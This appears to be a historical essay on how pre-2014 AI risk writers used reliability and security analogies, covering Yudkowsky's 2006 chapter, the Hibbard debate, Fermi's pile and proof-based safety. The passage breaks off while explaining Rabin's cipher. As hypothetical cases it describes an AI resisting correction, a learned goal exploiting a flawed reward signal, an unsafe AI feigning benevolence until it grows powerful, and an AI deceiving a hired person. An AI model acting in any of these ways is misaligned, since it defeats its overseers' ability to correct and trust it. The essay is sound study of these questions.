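# Reliability Analogies and Security Analogies in AI Risk Writing Before 2014

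## Chance, attack and search: three ways a system can fail

From 2001 onward, a small number of writers argued that an artificial intelligence much more capable than people could do irreparable harm even if its builders meant well. No such machine existed, so they explained the danger by comparing it with existing engineering. Some comparisons came from reliability engineering, which means designing a system, such as a bridge, a nuclear reactor or spacecraft software, to keep working despite random faults, wear, heavy loads and honest mistakes. A bridge builder, for example, adds steel to guard against weather, traffic and errors in his own arithmetic. Other comparisons came from security engineering, which means designing a system, such as a cipher or a bank network, to keep working while an intelligent attacker looks for ways to make it fail. A cryptographer has to guard against an attacker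 who has read the design. The writers on AI used both kinds of comparison, sometimes in the same text, but an argument based on one may not hold for the other.

Many of the texts came from the Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky wrote the earliest of them and coined the term Friendly AI for AI whose actions benefit humans and continue to do so as it improves itself. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director in 2011, wrote for its blog about security and safety-critical software, and academics such as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote papers on the subject during the same years. The period begins in June 2001, when the institute published Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. It ends with 2013 because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*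 brought the subject a far larger readership the following year, and later authors wrote with that book in mind.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

The usual vocabulary for the contrast comes from *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), in which the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham asked why cryptographic protocols go wrong so often. In these protocols, machines exchange perhaps two to five messages to identify a user or authorise a payment. Although these protocols are short, researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication. Anderson and Needham attributed this to an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compared designing a protocol for a network he controls to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

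In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out while the mainframe was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine checked what the customer typed against the strip. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number stored beside it. Honest customers would never have noticed, because random damage to the strip would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another and leave everything else intact. But a criminal with a card-encoding machine wrote somebody else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN, took the other person's money, and later taught other criminals to do the same.

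Experts missed gaps of the same sort. In a protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982, Alice sends Bob a secret key for their conversation, which she signs and then encrypts so that only Bob can open it. Bob can remove the encryption, re-encrypt the signed key for a third person, and impersonate Alice to that person until her timestamp expires. Abadi noticed this flaw twelve years later. A flaw in a protocol that Needham himself had published with Schroeder in 1978 went unnoticed for seventeen years.

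Anderson and Needham mention "Murphy's" computer, named after the proverb that whatever can go wrong will, only in passing and never define it. They describe the ordinary engineer's situation as a more or less good computer running a probably fairly bad program, and they hope that lessons from Satan's machine will help with it, particularly in fault-tolerant systems. The sharp contrast between Murphy and Satan comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) associated Murphy with random errors and mistakes, and Satan with an intelligent and malicious adversary who repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. He wrote that reliable software is much harder to write than ordinary software, and that secure software is "another matter entirely". Its designer has to work out how a thing can be made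 to fail, a habit Schneier called the security mindset in a 2008 essay. The foreword is dated May 2001, a month before *Creating Friendly AI*.

The two founding statements already differ on how security relates to reliability. Anderson and Needham expected insights from security to carry over to reliability, while Schneier, in his foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2001), stressed how different the two are. The book itself leans towards the first view, since it defines its subject as building systems that remain dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance", which covers accidents as well as attacks.

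The standard technical definitions draw the distinction differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and security as confidentiality, integrity (no unauthorised alterations) and availability to authorised users. These definitions are based on what is lost, whereas Schneier's is based on who or what causes the loss. The paper also notes that specialists in dependable computing had once considered only non-malicious faults, but had come to see that these were only part of the problem. Cause is the useful criterion for the AI texts, because the disagreement among them is about where the danger comes from.

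### What each tradition relies on

Reliability engineers design for more than the greatest load they expect, and this safety margin absorbs errors in their estimate. They install spare parts that take over when a part breaks, and they test under conditions somewhat harsher than those in which the system will work. These methods make sense when failures occur independently of the defences.

Security engineers begin with an attack model, a statement of what the opponent can do. In Anderson and Needham's model, the opponent controls the whole network. They admit that this may seem extreme, but point to satellite television, where pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the broadcaster's message cancelling an unpaid subscription. Security engineers also publish their designs so that other people will try to break them. Publication exposed the errors in the Denning–Sacco and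 Needham–Schroeder protocols, but the delays show that a few years without a reported flaw are weak evidence that a design is secure. Anderson and Needham also recommended logical analysis and rules of thumb, but didn't claim that either was complete.

The two traditions part most clearly over spare copies. Suppose one unit fails on one demand in a thousand. If a second unit fails independently of the first, both fail together on one demand in a million, and a system that needs only one of them has become a thousand times more reliable at the price of one more unit. Everything depends on the word "independently". Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, two reliability researchers at City University in London, set out the general case with this equation, which they apply to a pair of programs that watch a network for intruders:

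P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average failure rates of the two programs. θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing on each particular attack, and their covariance measures how much the attacks that defeat one program also tend to defeat the other. If the programs are identical copies that always fail on the same one case in a thousand, the product of Q_A and Q_B is still one in a million, but the covariance is 0.000999, so the pair fails once in a thousand cases, as often as a single copy would.

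Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the thirteen root servers on which the internet's naming system depends. Fires and floods at thirteen separate sites are close to independent, so the chance of losing all thirteen that way is negligible. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server has thirteen times the work, but if he finds a defect that opens a back door in all of them, the other twelve take almost no extra effort. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report on Microsoft's dominance of the software market, raised the same concern about personal computers, most of which ran one company's operating system and were therefore open to the same viruses and worms at the same time.

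Redundancy can still help against attackers. Littlewood and Strigini point to experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. The versions' failures were quite strongly correlated, so the combined system was much less reliable than independence would predict, but it was still much more reliable on average than a single version. If designers choose components with different weaknesses, their failures can even be negatively correlated. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that security can be treated probabilistically even though attacks are deliberate, because the system's owner does not know when the next successful attack will come.

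A flaw shared by a component and its backup can disable both without an attacker, as happened on the maiden flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two inertial reference units, the instruments that measure the rocket's attitude and movement. One was active and the other was its backup. Both ran the same software, which was practically that of the older Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a value related to horizontal motion grew too large for the integer format the program was converting it to. The specification required the processor to stop after any error of this kind, on the assumption that the error meant broken hardware and that the backup would still work. Both processors stopped almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

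The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in this way and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload within 80%, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal motion. Tests of the unit went beyond the environmental stresses expected on Ariane 5, but nobody ran it through Ariane 5's actual trajectory. *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA's summary of the findings, mentions thousands of corrections made during the programme's tests and reviews, and adds that the faulty function had served a purpose only before lift-off. The Board diagnosed a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Although nobody attacked the system, the design error defeated the margin, the spare and the tests together, much as an attack would have, so the line between Murphy and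 Satan is less clear than Schneier's foreword suggests.

### Search without hostility

The rates Q_A and Q_B in the equation are averages over everything that might happen to the system, weighted by how often each event happens. When faults are random, the weights don't depend on the system's flaws. A human attacker shifts the weight to events that defeat the defence. A search process can do the same without any intent to harm.

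An optimiser searches many options for the one that scores highest on its goal, and it need not be hostile to anyone. For example, a program might search for the cheapest bridge design that passes a strength calculation. If the calculation wrongly rates some odd shape as strong when it contains hardly any steel, the program will return that shape, because the error lets a very cheap design pass.

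The effect can be strong. Suppose a scoring rule is sound for nearly every option but wrongly gives a very high score to one in 100,000.

Someone who picks an option at random gets a flawed one 0.001% of the time. This is Murphy's case, failure by chance, and the risk would be tolerable for many purposes.

A human attacker who wants a flawed option and can recognise one keeps looking until he finds one. If he tries options at random, he needs 100,000 attempts on average, but far fewer if he understands how the scoring rule works. The flaw's rarity protects the defender only by slowing the attacker down.

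An optimiser scores a million options and takes the top one. Each option has a chance of 1 − 0.00001 of being sound, so the chance that all million are sound is that figure multiplied by itself a million times, about 0.005%. In every other case at least one flawed option is present and wins. The chance of a flawed choice is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

The scoring rule has not changed between the three cases. What has changed is how many options compete for the top place:

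| Options searched | Chance that the top-scoring option is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. Engineers who check 10,000 options at random have about a 90% chance of finding no flaw, yet the same rule will almost surely fail once a search covers a million. Redundancy behaves as it did with the root servers. Engineers could add a second scoring rule and let an option win only if both rules rate it highly. If the second rule makes independent mistakes, also at a rate of one in 100,000, both rules err on the same option once in ten billion, and the chance of a flawed winner among a million options falls to about 0.01%. The chance stays at 99.995% if the second rule is a copy of the first.

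The result rests on two assumptions, and real cases may break either. The first is that every error is large enough to lift a flawed option above every accurate score. If errors add only a little, a sound option may still score highest. The second is that errors occur independently across the options. If the options instead came in groups of 1,000 near-identical designs, with each group either all sound or all flawed, a million options would amount to only 1,000 independent draws, and the chance of a flawed winner would drop from near certainty to about 1%. Designs in real searches do resemble one another, so the 99.995% figure illustrates how selection works and is not an estimate for any actual machine. A wrongly scored option may also be merely a poor bridge rather than a catastrophe.

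The optimiser shares features with both older threats. Like random failure, it involves no intent to harm and is no more likely to strike when failure would hurt most. Like an attacker, it finds the one bad case in 100,000. If engineers correct only that flaw, it finds another, since a million options contain ten flawed ones on average. But a human attacker who finds the scoring rule sound can still bribe the operator or steal the key, while the optimiser in the example can only choose among the options it has. To compare an advanced AI with an attacker in the full sense, a writer also needs a reason to think that the AI's options would include acting against the people and safeguards around it.

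## Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter on global risk: bridges, alchemy and the first reactor

In a chapter for general academic readers, Yudkowsky compared the task of building a safe AI to building a bridge. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* was published in 2008 in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but the draft dates from August 2006. He admitted that AI was the hardest of the book's risks to discuss. Researchers can use statistics to assign a small annual probability to an asteroid strike, and a well-confirmed model to rule out some imagined physics disasters, but they have no such statistics or model for AI. In his opening sentence, he wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it".

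### At least 30 tons

The bridge argument starts from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no general procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether it computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers nevertheless build chips that multiply reliably. Yudkowsky explains that chip designers never have to judge an arbitrary design, because they deliberately use only designs they can understand.

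Civil engineers do the same. They don't need to predict whether an arbitrary structure would carry 30-ton vehicles, because they only have to design one bridge that they know will. They also allow a safety margin. If an engineer calculates that a bridge will bear 50 tons, and the calculation is off by as much as a third, the bridge will still bear at least 30 tons. An exact figure would reflect well on the engineer, but users of the bridge don't need it. Yudkowsky adds that rigorously proving the vaguer claim may take much of the same theory as an exact calculation, so a safety margin doesn't make up for not knowing the theory.

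He then applies this to AI. People who ask whether "AIs" will attack with robot armies or cure cancer are asking about the arbitrary structure. The useful task is to choose a particular design that someone can justifiably say will have good effects. He uses the same reasoning to answer critics who call Friendly AI impossible because any powerful AI could rewrite its own code. Their claim covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Chip designers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets a written specification, and Yudkowsky suggests an AI might check changes to itself in a similar way.

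Yudkowsky contrasts building bridges and chips with alchemy. Alchemists expected some sequence of reagents to turn lead into gold, but could not say how much lead would make how much gold, or why the reagents wouldn't turn gold into lead instead. He puts some early AI researchers nearer to the alchemists than to civil engineers, because they expected a layered neural network to be "intelligent" once trained by backpropagation, a method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors. The example has aged awkwardly, since networks trained by backpropagation later became the basis of the most capable AI systems. It still supports his point about safety, because people can get an impressive result from a method without knowing what else they have produced.

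Yudkowsky describes a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms, much as natural selection accumulated useful mutations, until they have an intelligent program that none of them deeply understands. They believe it will be friendly but have no detailed idea of what friendliness means or what would produce it. Their ignorance need not be deadly if they recognize it, but disaster comes when someone presses a button in the mistaken belief that it does something harmless.

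This account has no attacker, and Yudkowsky warns against assuming one without an argument. He gives the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" to the reasoning that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them. The argument that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could do so commits the same fallacy by ignoring the AI's motives.

The bridge argument shows that the unpredictability of AI in general doesn't prevent somebody from building a predictable one, but not that anyone knows how to find such a design. The philosopher Colin Allen made this point in a reply printed with the 2012 reprint, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that engineers start from existing platforms, not from a target alone, and adapt them through cycles of testing and refinement. Allen wanted to know where a builder of Friendly AI should begin,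 and complained that the chapter gave no more practical help than a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. He has a good case, because a bridge builder's confidence owes a lot to earlier bridges, including the ones that fell down. The chapter expresses similar confidence about AI without a comparable record to support it.

### The wrong goal and the misunderstood program

Yudkowsky divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into two loose categories. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to make the wrong thing, so they would help nobody even if they succeeded. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work the way its builders think it does, because they have misunderstood their own code. A project can fail in both ways. He calls the border between them thin, since working out what to want often takes technical knowledge.

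Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism, libertarianism or any other favourite political system. Many early communists, he writes, were honest idealists who expected labourers to work shorter hours and live better. They wanted people to be better off and predicted that communism would make them so. If programmers build in the political system instead of the goal it was meant to serve, the AI has no way to drop communism when the prediction turns out false. The AI could correct its programmers' factual mistakes if they understood inference well enough. Yudkowsky imagines programmers from before Copernicus, whose AI might still discover that the Earth goes round the Sun.

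Yudkowsky's example of a technical failure is a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In a 2001 journal article, Hibbard suggested that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that they would be rewarded by human happiness and punished by human unhappiness.

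Yudkowsky contrasts this with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, so they took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then sorted all 100 remaining photographs correctly. The Pentagon soon handed the program back because the network did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy weather from sunny.

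Yudkowsky says in a note that the story may be apocryphal and that he could find no first-hand account, though he adds that failures of this type are a serious concern for people who build neural networks. Allen remembered hearing it more than 25 years earlier. The story is therefore not evidence of how often such failures occur, but it explains how one could get past a careful test. A network that guessed at random would have almost no chance of sorting 100 photographs correctly, so the researchers were right to rule out luck. Their test failed because the training and test photographs shared the same accidental link between tanks and clouds. The engineers of Ariane 5 had a similar problem when they tested the guidance unit under harsh conditions but never on the rocket's actual trajectory.

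In Yudkowsky's version of Hibbard's proposal, conditions change because the AI itself becomes more capable. While the AI is weak, it can obtain smiles only by doing things that please people, so it appears to work. A superintelligent AI might be able to cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, and if its learned category includes these pictures, they would satisfy its goal far more fully than people ever could. By then, he writes, the AI might actively resist correction, and would probably win. The builders may therefore face an opponent, but only because of an honest mistake they made before anyone opposed them.

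### Hibbard's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Hibbard read an early draft and objected on public mailing lists in June 2006. He wrote that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's, so the story refuted somebody else's idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than any person and would not mistake a tiny picture for a human being. He had also changed his proposal since 2001. His 2004 paper replaced the hard-wired recognition with two ongoing learning processes. One would learn to recognise people and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement, and the other would learn how to act, rewarded by recognised happiness.

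Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the tank story illustrated a general difficulty with learning from examples, and that Hibbard had described no algorithm that avoided it. A neural network the size of a galaxy could have learned about clouds from the same photographs, just as the small one did. The mistake looks stupid only to people who already know which result the programmers wanted. He saw no relevant difference between Hibbard's 2001 and 2004 proposals. He said he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted him to quote named people, and most others had made the same suggestion only in conversation or by email.

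In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that reinforcement learning is the general problem of learning from rewards, not a particular algorithm, and that many algorithms can address it, including some that nobody has invented. He counted natural selection and the scientific method as examples, and he believed that human brains also work this way, which would make reinforcement learning sufficient for intelligence. He argued to Yudkowsky that if reinforcement learning can't produce intelligence, it can't produce a dangerous machine, and that if it can, the resulting machine will be able to tell a person from a drawing of a face. He considered it a contradiction for a machine to be clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell the two apart.

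Yudkowsky's response, which Hibbard quotes at length, separates telling things apart from classifying them. Any program can tell a smiling person from a tiny smiley, because the two images contain different data. But nothing in the images determines whether the smiley belongs with the smiles. In his example, the AI learns from three human smiles marked "plus" and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". Both the rule "a smiling human" and the rule "anything shaped like a smile" fit all fifteen items. When the grown AI encounters smileys, the two rules classify them differently, and more computing power won't reveal which rule the programmers meant. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as the way the AI was inclined to generalise before it saw any examples.

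Hibbard answered that people constantly rely on one another to classify things alike, and that an AI would learn to do the same if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. People clearly agree that a smiley is not a person.

Hibbard was right that a story about one primitive network can't show that every reinforcement learner must fail, and Yudkowsky never demonstrated that stronger claim. But the dilemma fails, because a machine might know exactly what people mean by happiness and still get its reward from something else, just as a tax adviser can know the purpose of a law and earn his fee from its loophole. The 2004 design tries to solve this by rewarding agreement itself, but the machine then needs a way to recognise agreement. Yudkowsky imagined molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of the smileys. The same problem recurs unless a design ties the reward to people's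 actual judgement, rather than to some sign of it that the machine can manufacture. Neither man had an experiment to settle whether such a design was possible.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much assurance to ask for. Hibbard thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and that "more likely" was about the best anyone could hope for. Yudkowsky mentioned Hibbard's objection and his 2004 proposal in a note he added to the chapter.

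### Fermi's pile

The chapter's longest engineering story is about the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

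On 2 December 1942 Fermi's reactor, or "pile", reached a k of 1.0006. Yudkowsky's chapter reports that he let it run for 28 minutes while the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, and explains where the two minutes come from. Every 100 fissions release 242 neutrons almost at once, within about 0.0001 seconds, and 1.58 more after an average of ten seconds. These few late neutrons raise the average delay between one generation and the next to about a tenth of a second. (The chapter's own figures give nearer 0.065 seconds, so it rounds generously.) Two minutes then hold about 1,200 generations, and

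1.0006^1,200 ≈ 2

If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same k, a state called prompt criticality, the intensity would have doubled about every tenth of a second. The intensity in Fermi's pile took 28 minutes to double fourteen times, an increase of some 16,000 times. At the prompt rate, this would have taken about a second and a half. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a declassified Los Alamos paper, likewise says that delayed neutrons made the early reactors easy to control.

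Yudkowsky offers the pile as evidence that growth can jump at a threshold. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, the series dies out after about 1,700 in all. If the average is 1.0006, the series can keep growing. The physicists had stacked their material slowly and steadily, yet the pile's behaviour changed completely as k passed 1. He also warns against judging the speed of a finished AI by the slow progress of AI research, since the physicists took years to build the pile but neutrons multiplied in it within fractions of a second.

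This argument is about growth and involves neither random faults nor an attacker. It shows that a steady cause can have an abrupt effect, but it can't show that AI self-improvement has a multiplication factor, or that the factor would stay above 1 once the easy improvements had run out. Yudkowsky calls the case "loosely analogous" and admits that he has no precise theory to calculate from, although he thinks a sharp jump is most likely. If he is right, engineers would have very little time to notice and repair a fault. He therefore states a one-chance requirement, that the first sufficiently powerful AI must contain no unrecoverable error because nobody could correct it afterwards. He also argues that somebody has to get Friendly AI right at this first attempt before others build AI to a lower standard.

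The same story is also about builders who calculated in advance, and this use of it concerns reliability. Fermi calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Herbert Anderson's crew finished layer 57 the night before the test, took a measurement, then put the neutron-absorbing control rods back and padlocked them in place. The next day Fermi had the last rod drawn out gradually and announced where on the graph the intensity would level off. His predictions were correct, according to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*. At about half past eleven, an emergency rod dropped automatically and shut the pile down while it was still below the threshold, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. Before the final withdrawal that afternoon, he said that this time the trace would climb and not level off.

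The chapter recounts all this without drawing an engineering lesson from it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a much later retelling on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does draw one. Fermi's team already knew about prompt and delayed neutrons, so they stopped at 100.06 per cent and didn't go the further 0.65 per cent or so that would have made the pile prompt critical.

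According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the American bomb project, the pile worked when it was only partly complete, which indicated that the multiplication factors calculated from earlier experiments had been too low. This was a dangerous error because the pile was more reactive than the calculations implied. It did no harm because the team took measurements throughout the assembly, partly to avoid reaching the critical size by accident, and used them to predict where the critical point would come. Fermi's success therefore depended on both theory and a gradual approach that could expose the theory's mistakes. An AI project could copy that method only if it could measure something that gave warning before the threshold, as the levelling trace did, and the chapter identifies no such quantity.

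### A bridge built for lorries

The chapter instead offers a very large safety margin. Yudkowsky tells designers to assume that the AI will have absolute power, and calls this a conservative engineering assumption that exposes design flaws. An AI that would harm people if it had magical powers is wrongly designed, whether or not it ever gets them. He returns to the bridge to explain why designers should prepare for the hardest case. Cars can cross a bridge built for lorries, and an AI designed to stay friendly under extreme conditions will probably stay friendly under milder ones, but the reverse doesn't hold.

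The bridge comparison works only if an AI's power affects its safety the way weight affects a bridge. A bridge that bears 30 tons will also bear 20, and a heavier lorry only puts more force on the same beams. A more powerful AI also searches more options, so it is more likely to find one that its makers scored wrongly. Yudkowsky allows for this by requiring the design to hold at the AI's maximum power, but a builder still has to find out whether it would, and cannot do so with a trial run.

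Yudkowsky introduces security comparisons at the same point in the chapter. "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security," he writes, and he tells programmers to assume that the AI has full access to its own code. He also imagines how an AI might get from protein design to molecular machinery within about a week, using mail-order laboratories and a person it has paid or deceived. He likens this to intruders combining several weaknesses in a computer system until they control all of it. The AI is the attacker in that passage, but his remedy is for builders to choose an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, rather than to build a stronger barrier. He holds that if the AI ever forms the intention to stop being Friendly, the design has already failed, so an attacking AI in the chapter is mostly a sign that its builders have made an error.

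### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

Yudkowsky included himself among the careless builders. His blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them. In 2001 he already accepted that Friendly AI was a problem, but he did not feel that failure could really happen. He writes that he had not realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and compares himself to a teenager who agrees that people die in car crashes but doesn't wear a seat belt.

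The post describes Nature in personal terms, but unlike the opponent in Satan's computer, it has no plan and doesn't choose its moment. Good intentions, following the rules of science and clever arguments for taking the risk don't protect anyone. Yudkowsky adds that he was not being "graded on a curve", so a project could be the best of the candidates and still kill everyone. This fits reliability better than security, because a lock may be good enough if it sends the burglar to the house next door, but a weak bridge is no safer just because the bridges nearby are weaker.

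Yudkowsky accuses other AI researchers of fearing the wrong thing. He suggests that they can vividly imagine a rival getting the result first, but can't imagine their own mistake killing six billion people. He compares the mistake to stepping on a landmine, which will explode however clever someone's reasons were for stepping on unchecked ground. He concludes that, in his earlier ignorance, he could have been saved only by refusing to take another step until he positively knew the ground was safe.

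The AI researcher Shane Legg objected in the comments that the rule was itself risky. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things and take so long that somebody else built a powerful AI first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in arriving sooner with a plan that nobody knew to be good. Legg's first complaint resembles the one Allen later made about the bridge, and the reply doesn't answer it, since a builder may need a concrete design before he can check it for dangers. The post also doesn't say what would count as knowing that the ground is safe, though one reader thought it would have to be a proof.

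## Proofs of safety: what was borrowed from chip design and from cryptography

The Singularity Institute's writers wanted proof for a more specific reason than a general fear of unseen dangers. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), a short summary of the institute's position, separates two kinds of mistake that an AI might make. If the AI tries a tactic and it fails, the AI can correct its picture of the world and try again. But when the AI rewrites itself, it may have to make a million code changes in a row without a single catastrophic one, so the one-chance requirement applies to every change.

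They don't expect a well-made AI to corrupt its goals on purpose. They compare it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people. The comparison assumes Gandhi knows what the pill does. An AI that misjudged the effect of a change to itself could corrupt its goals by accident, and afterwards it would not want to change them back.

### The arithmetic of a million changes

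Yudkowsky and colleagues give no failure rate, but a simple calculation shows why the number of changes matters. Suppose every change has the same chance, p, of ruining the AI's goals, and that the failures are independent of one another. The chance that all n changes succeed is then

(1 − p)^n

| Chance that one change fails | Chance that a million changes all succeed | Chance that a billion changes all succeed |
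|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 37% | practically 0 |
| one in a billion | 99.9% | 37% |
| one in a trillion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Even if a programmer got 999,999 of every million changes right, the AI's goals would probably still end up ruined.

Testing can hardly establish the lower failure rates. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, a team would need about three billion trials without a failure, because a system with exactly that rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. The results could also be misleading. The 2010 summary warns that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, because it couldn't pursue its goals if people destroyed it first.

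The calculation depends heavily on p staying the same, but an AI that improves itself may also get better at checking its own changes. If the first change had a 1% chance of failing and each later change had half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed 2%, however many changes followed. The 2010 summary gives no reason to think that the risk per change would stay constant. But nobody could count on it falling that fast, and the early changes, which the AI makes when it is least competent, would carry the most risk.

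### Why chip designers looked like a model

Proof appealed to Yudkowsky because it would remove the independent chances of failure from this calculation. He explained why in a September 2005 mailing-list comment, which Luke Muehlhauser later quoted in a footnote to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct on its own within the age of the universe, but that people can choose the intermediate results, or lemmas, and a machine can then verify the whole proof. He didn't claim that this gives certainty, since the axioms might contradict one another. But if they are consistent, he argued, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure."

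Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a flaw in the axioms or in the program that checks the proofs, and that nothing else can go wrong. If every change has to pass the same check, the AI's goals have at least a 99.9% chance of surviving, whether it makes one change or a million. A shared flaw was the great danger for the internet's root servers, because one surviving server was enough. But a self-modifying AI needs all of its changes to succeed, so its builders are better off relying on one shared check, which they can also examine much more closely than they could examine a million separate changes.

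A mechanical check distinguishes these proofs from the ones in mathematics journals. Harrison's *Formal Proof* defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed repertoire of steps, so that a computer can normally check it mechanically. Engineers who formally verify a chip usually write their proofs in such a language. Processor makers have good reason to do this, since a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium cost the company $475 million in 1994.

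Yudkowsky made the comparison with chips at greater length in his 2006 chapter. He considered formal proof a good idea for a chip with 155 million transistors that its makers can't patch after selling it. In the process he described, a human engineer chooses the next lemma, a complex program finds the detailed steps that lead to it, and a much simpler program checks each step. The engineers don't have to trust the complex program, because the simple one will reject its mistakes. He suggested, without working it out, that one way for an AI to keep its goals stable through a great many changes to its own code might be to combine a mathematician's ability to invent large designs with the checker's extreme reliability.

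The 2010 summary by Yudkowsky and colleagues treats the chip as the environment in which an AI's code runs, rather than as an example of how engineers verify a design. Because this environment is "almost perfectly deterministic", so that the same instructions give the same results, they infer that people may be able to make strong guarantees about the AI's motives, including how it rewrites itself. They offer no such guarantee about what happens when it acts in the world. Inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not have shown that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but it might have shown that the program searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. They cite Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as an existing toy example of safe self-change. It is a theoretical program that makes provably optimal improvements to itself under certain assumptions.

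This standard excluded much of the AI of the time. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that Friendly AI needs repeated self-improvement that precisely preserves a stable target. Evolutionary programming, which breeds code by random variation and selection, produces code that usually does what people ask under the conditions they tested, but may also do something else. Users of neural networks have no idea how the networks reach decisions. He compared the situation to the Y2K problem, the expensive repair of software whose programmers had not foreseen the year 2000. He feared that powerful, publicly available methods could produce an unfriendly AI but would be useless for building a Friendly one unless researchers redid three decades of work.

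The chip comparison is strongest on whether a goal survives a long series of changes, and it helps much less with choosing the goal. A processor's designers can define multiplication and check their specification against arithmetic that everybody accepts. Nobody had a comparable definition of friendliness in 2006 or 2010. If an AI's builders specified the wrong goal, a proof of goal preservation would guarantee that the AI kept that wrong goal through a million changes.

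### Rabin's cipher and the helpful victim

Muehlhauser's 2013 post for MIRI took its main example from cryptography, where people had described systems as "provably secure" for decades. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published a cipher with a proof that anyone who could decrypt its messages could also factor a large number. Mathematicians know no fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, so the cipher seemed very secure.

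To use the cipher, Bob secretly chooses two large prime numbers and publishes their product, n. Anyone can then send him a number as a message by squaring it, dividing by n and sending the remainder. To recover the message, Bob finds the remainder's square roots, meaning the numbers whose squares leave that same remainder when divided by n. He can do this easily because he knows the two primes. There are normally four such roots, and one of them is the message.

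Rabin's proof turns a decryption method into a factoring method. Suppose a machine can find these square roots without being given the primes. Its owner picks a number at random, squares it and gives the machine the remainder. The remainder doesn't show which of the four roots he started from, so half the time the machine returns a root that he can combine with his number in a short calculation to get one of the primes. A fast machine for breaking the cipher could therefore be used to factor quickly, so if factoring is hard, no such machine can exist.

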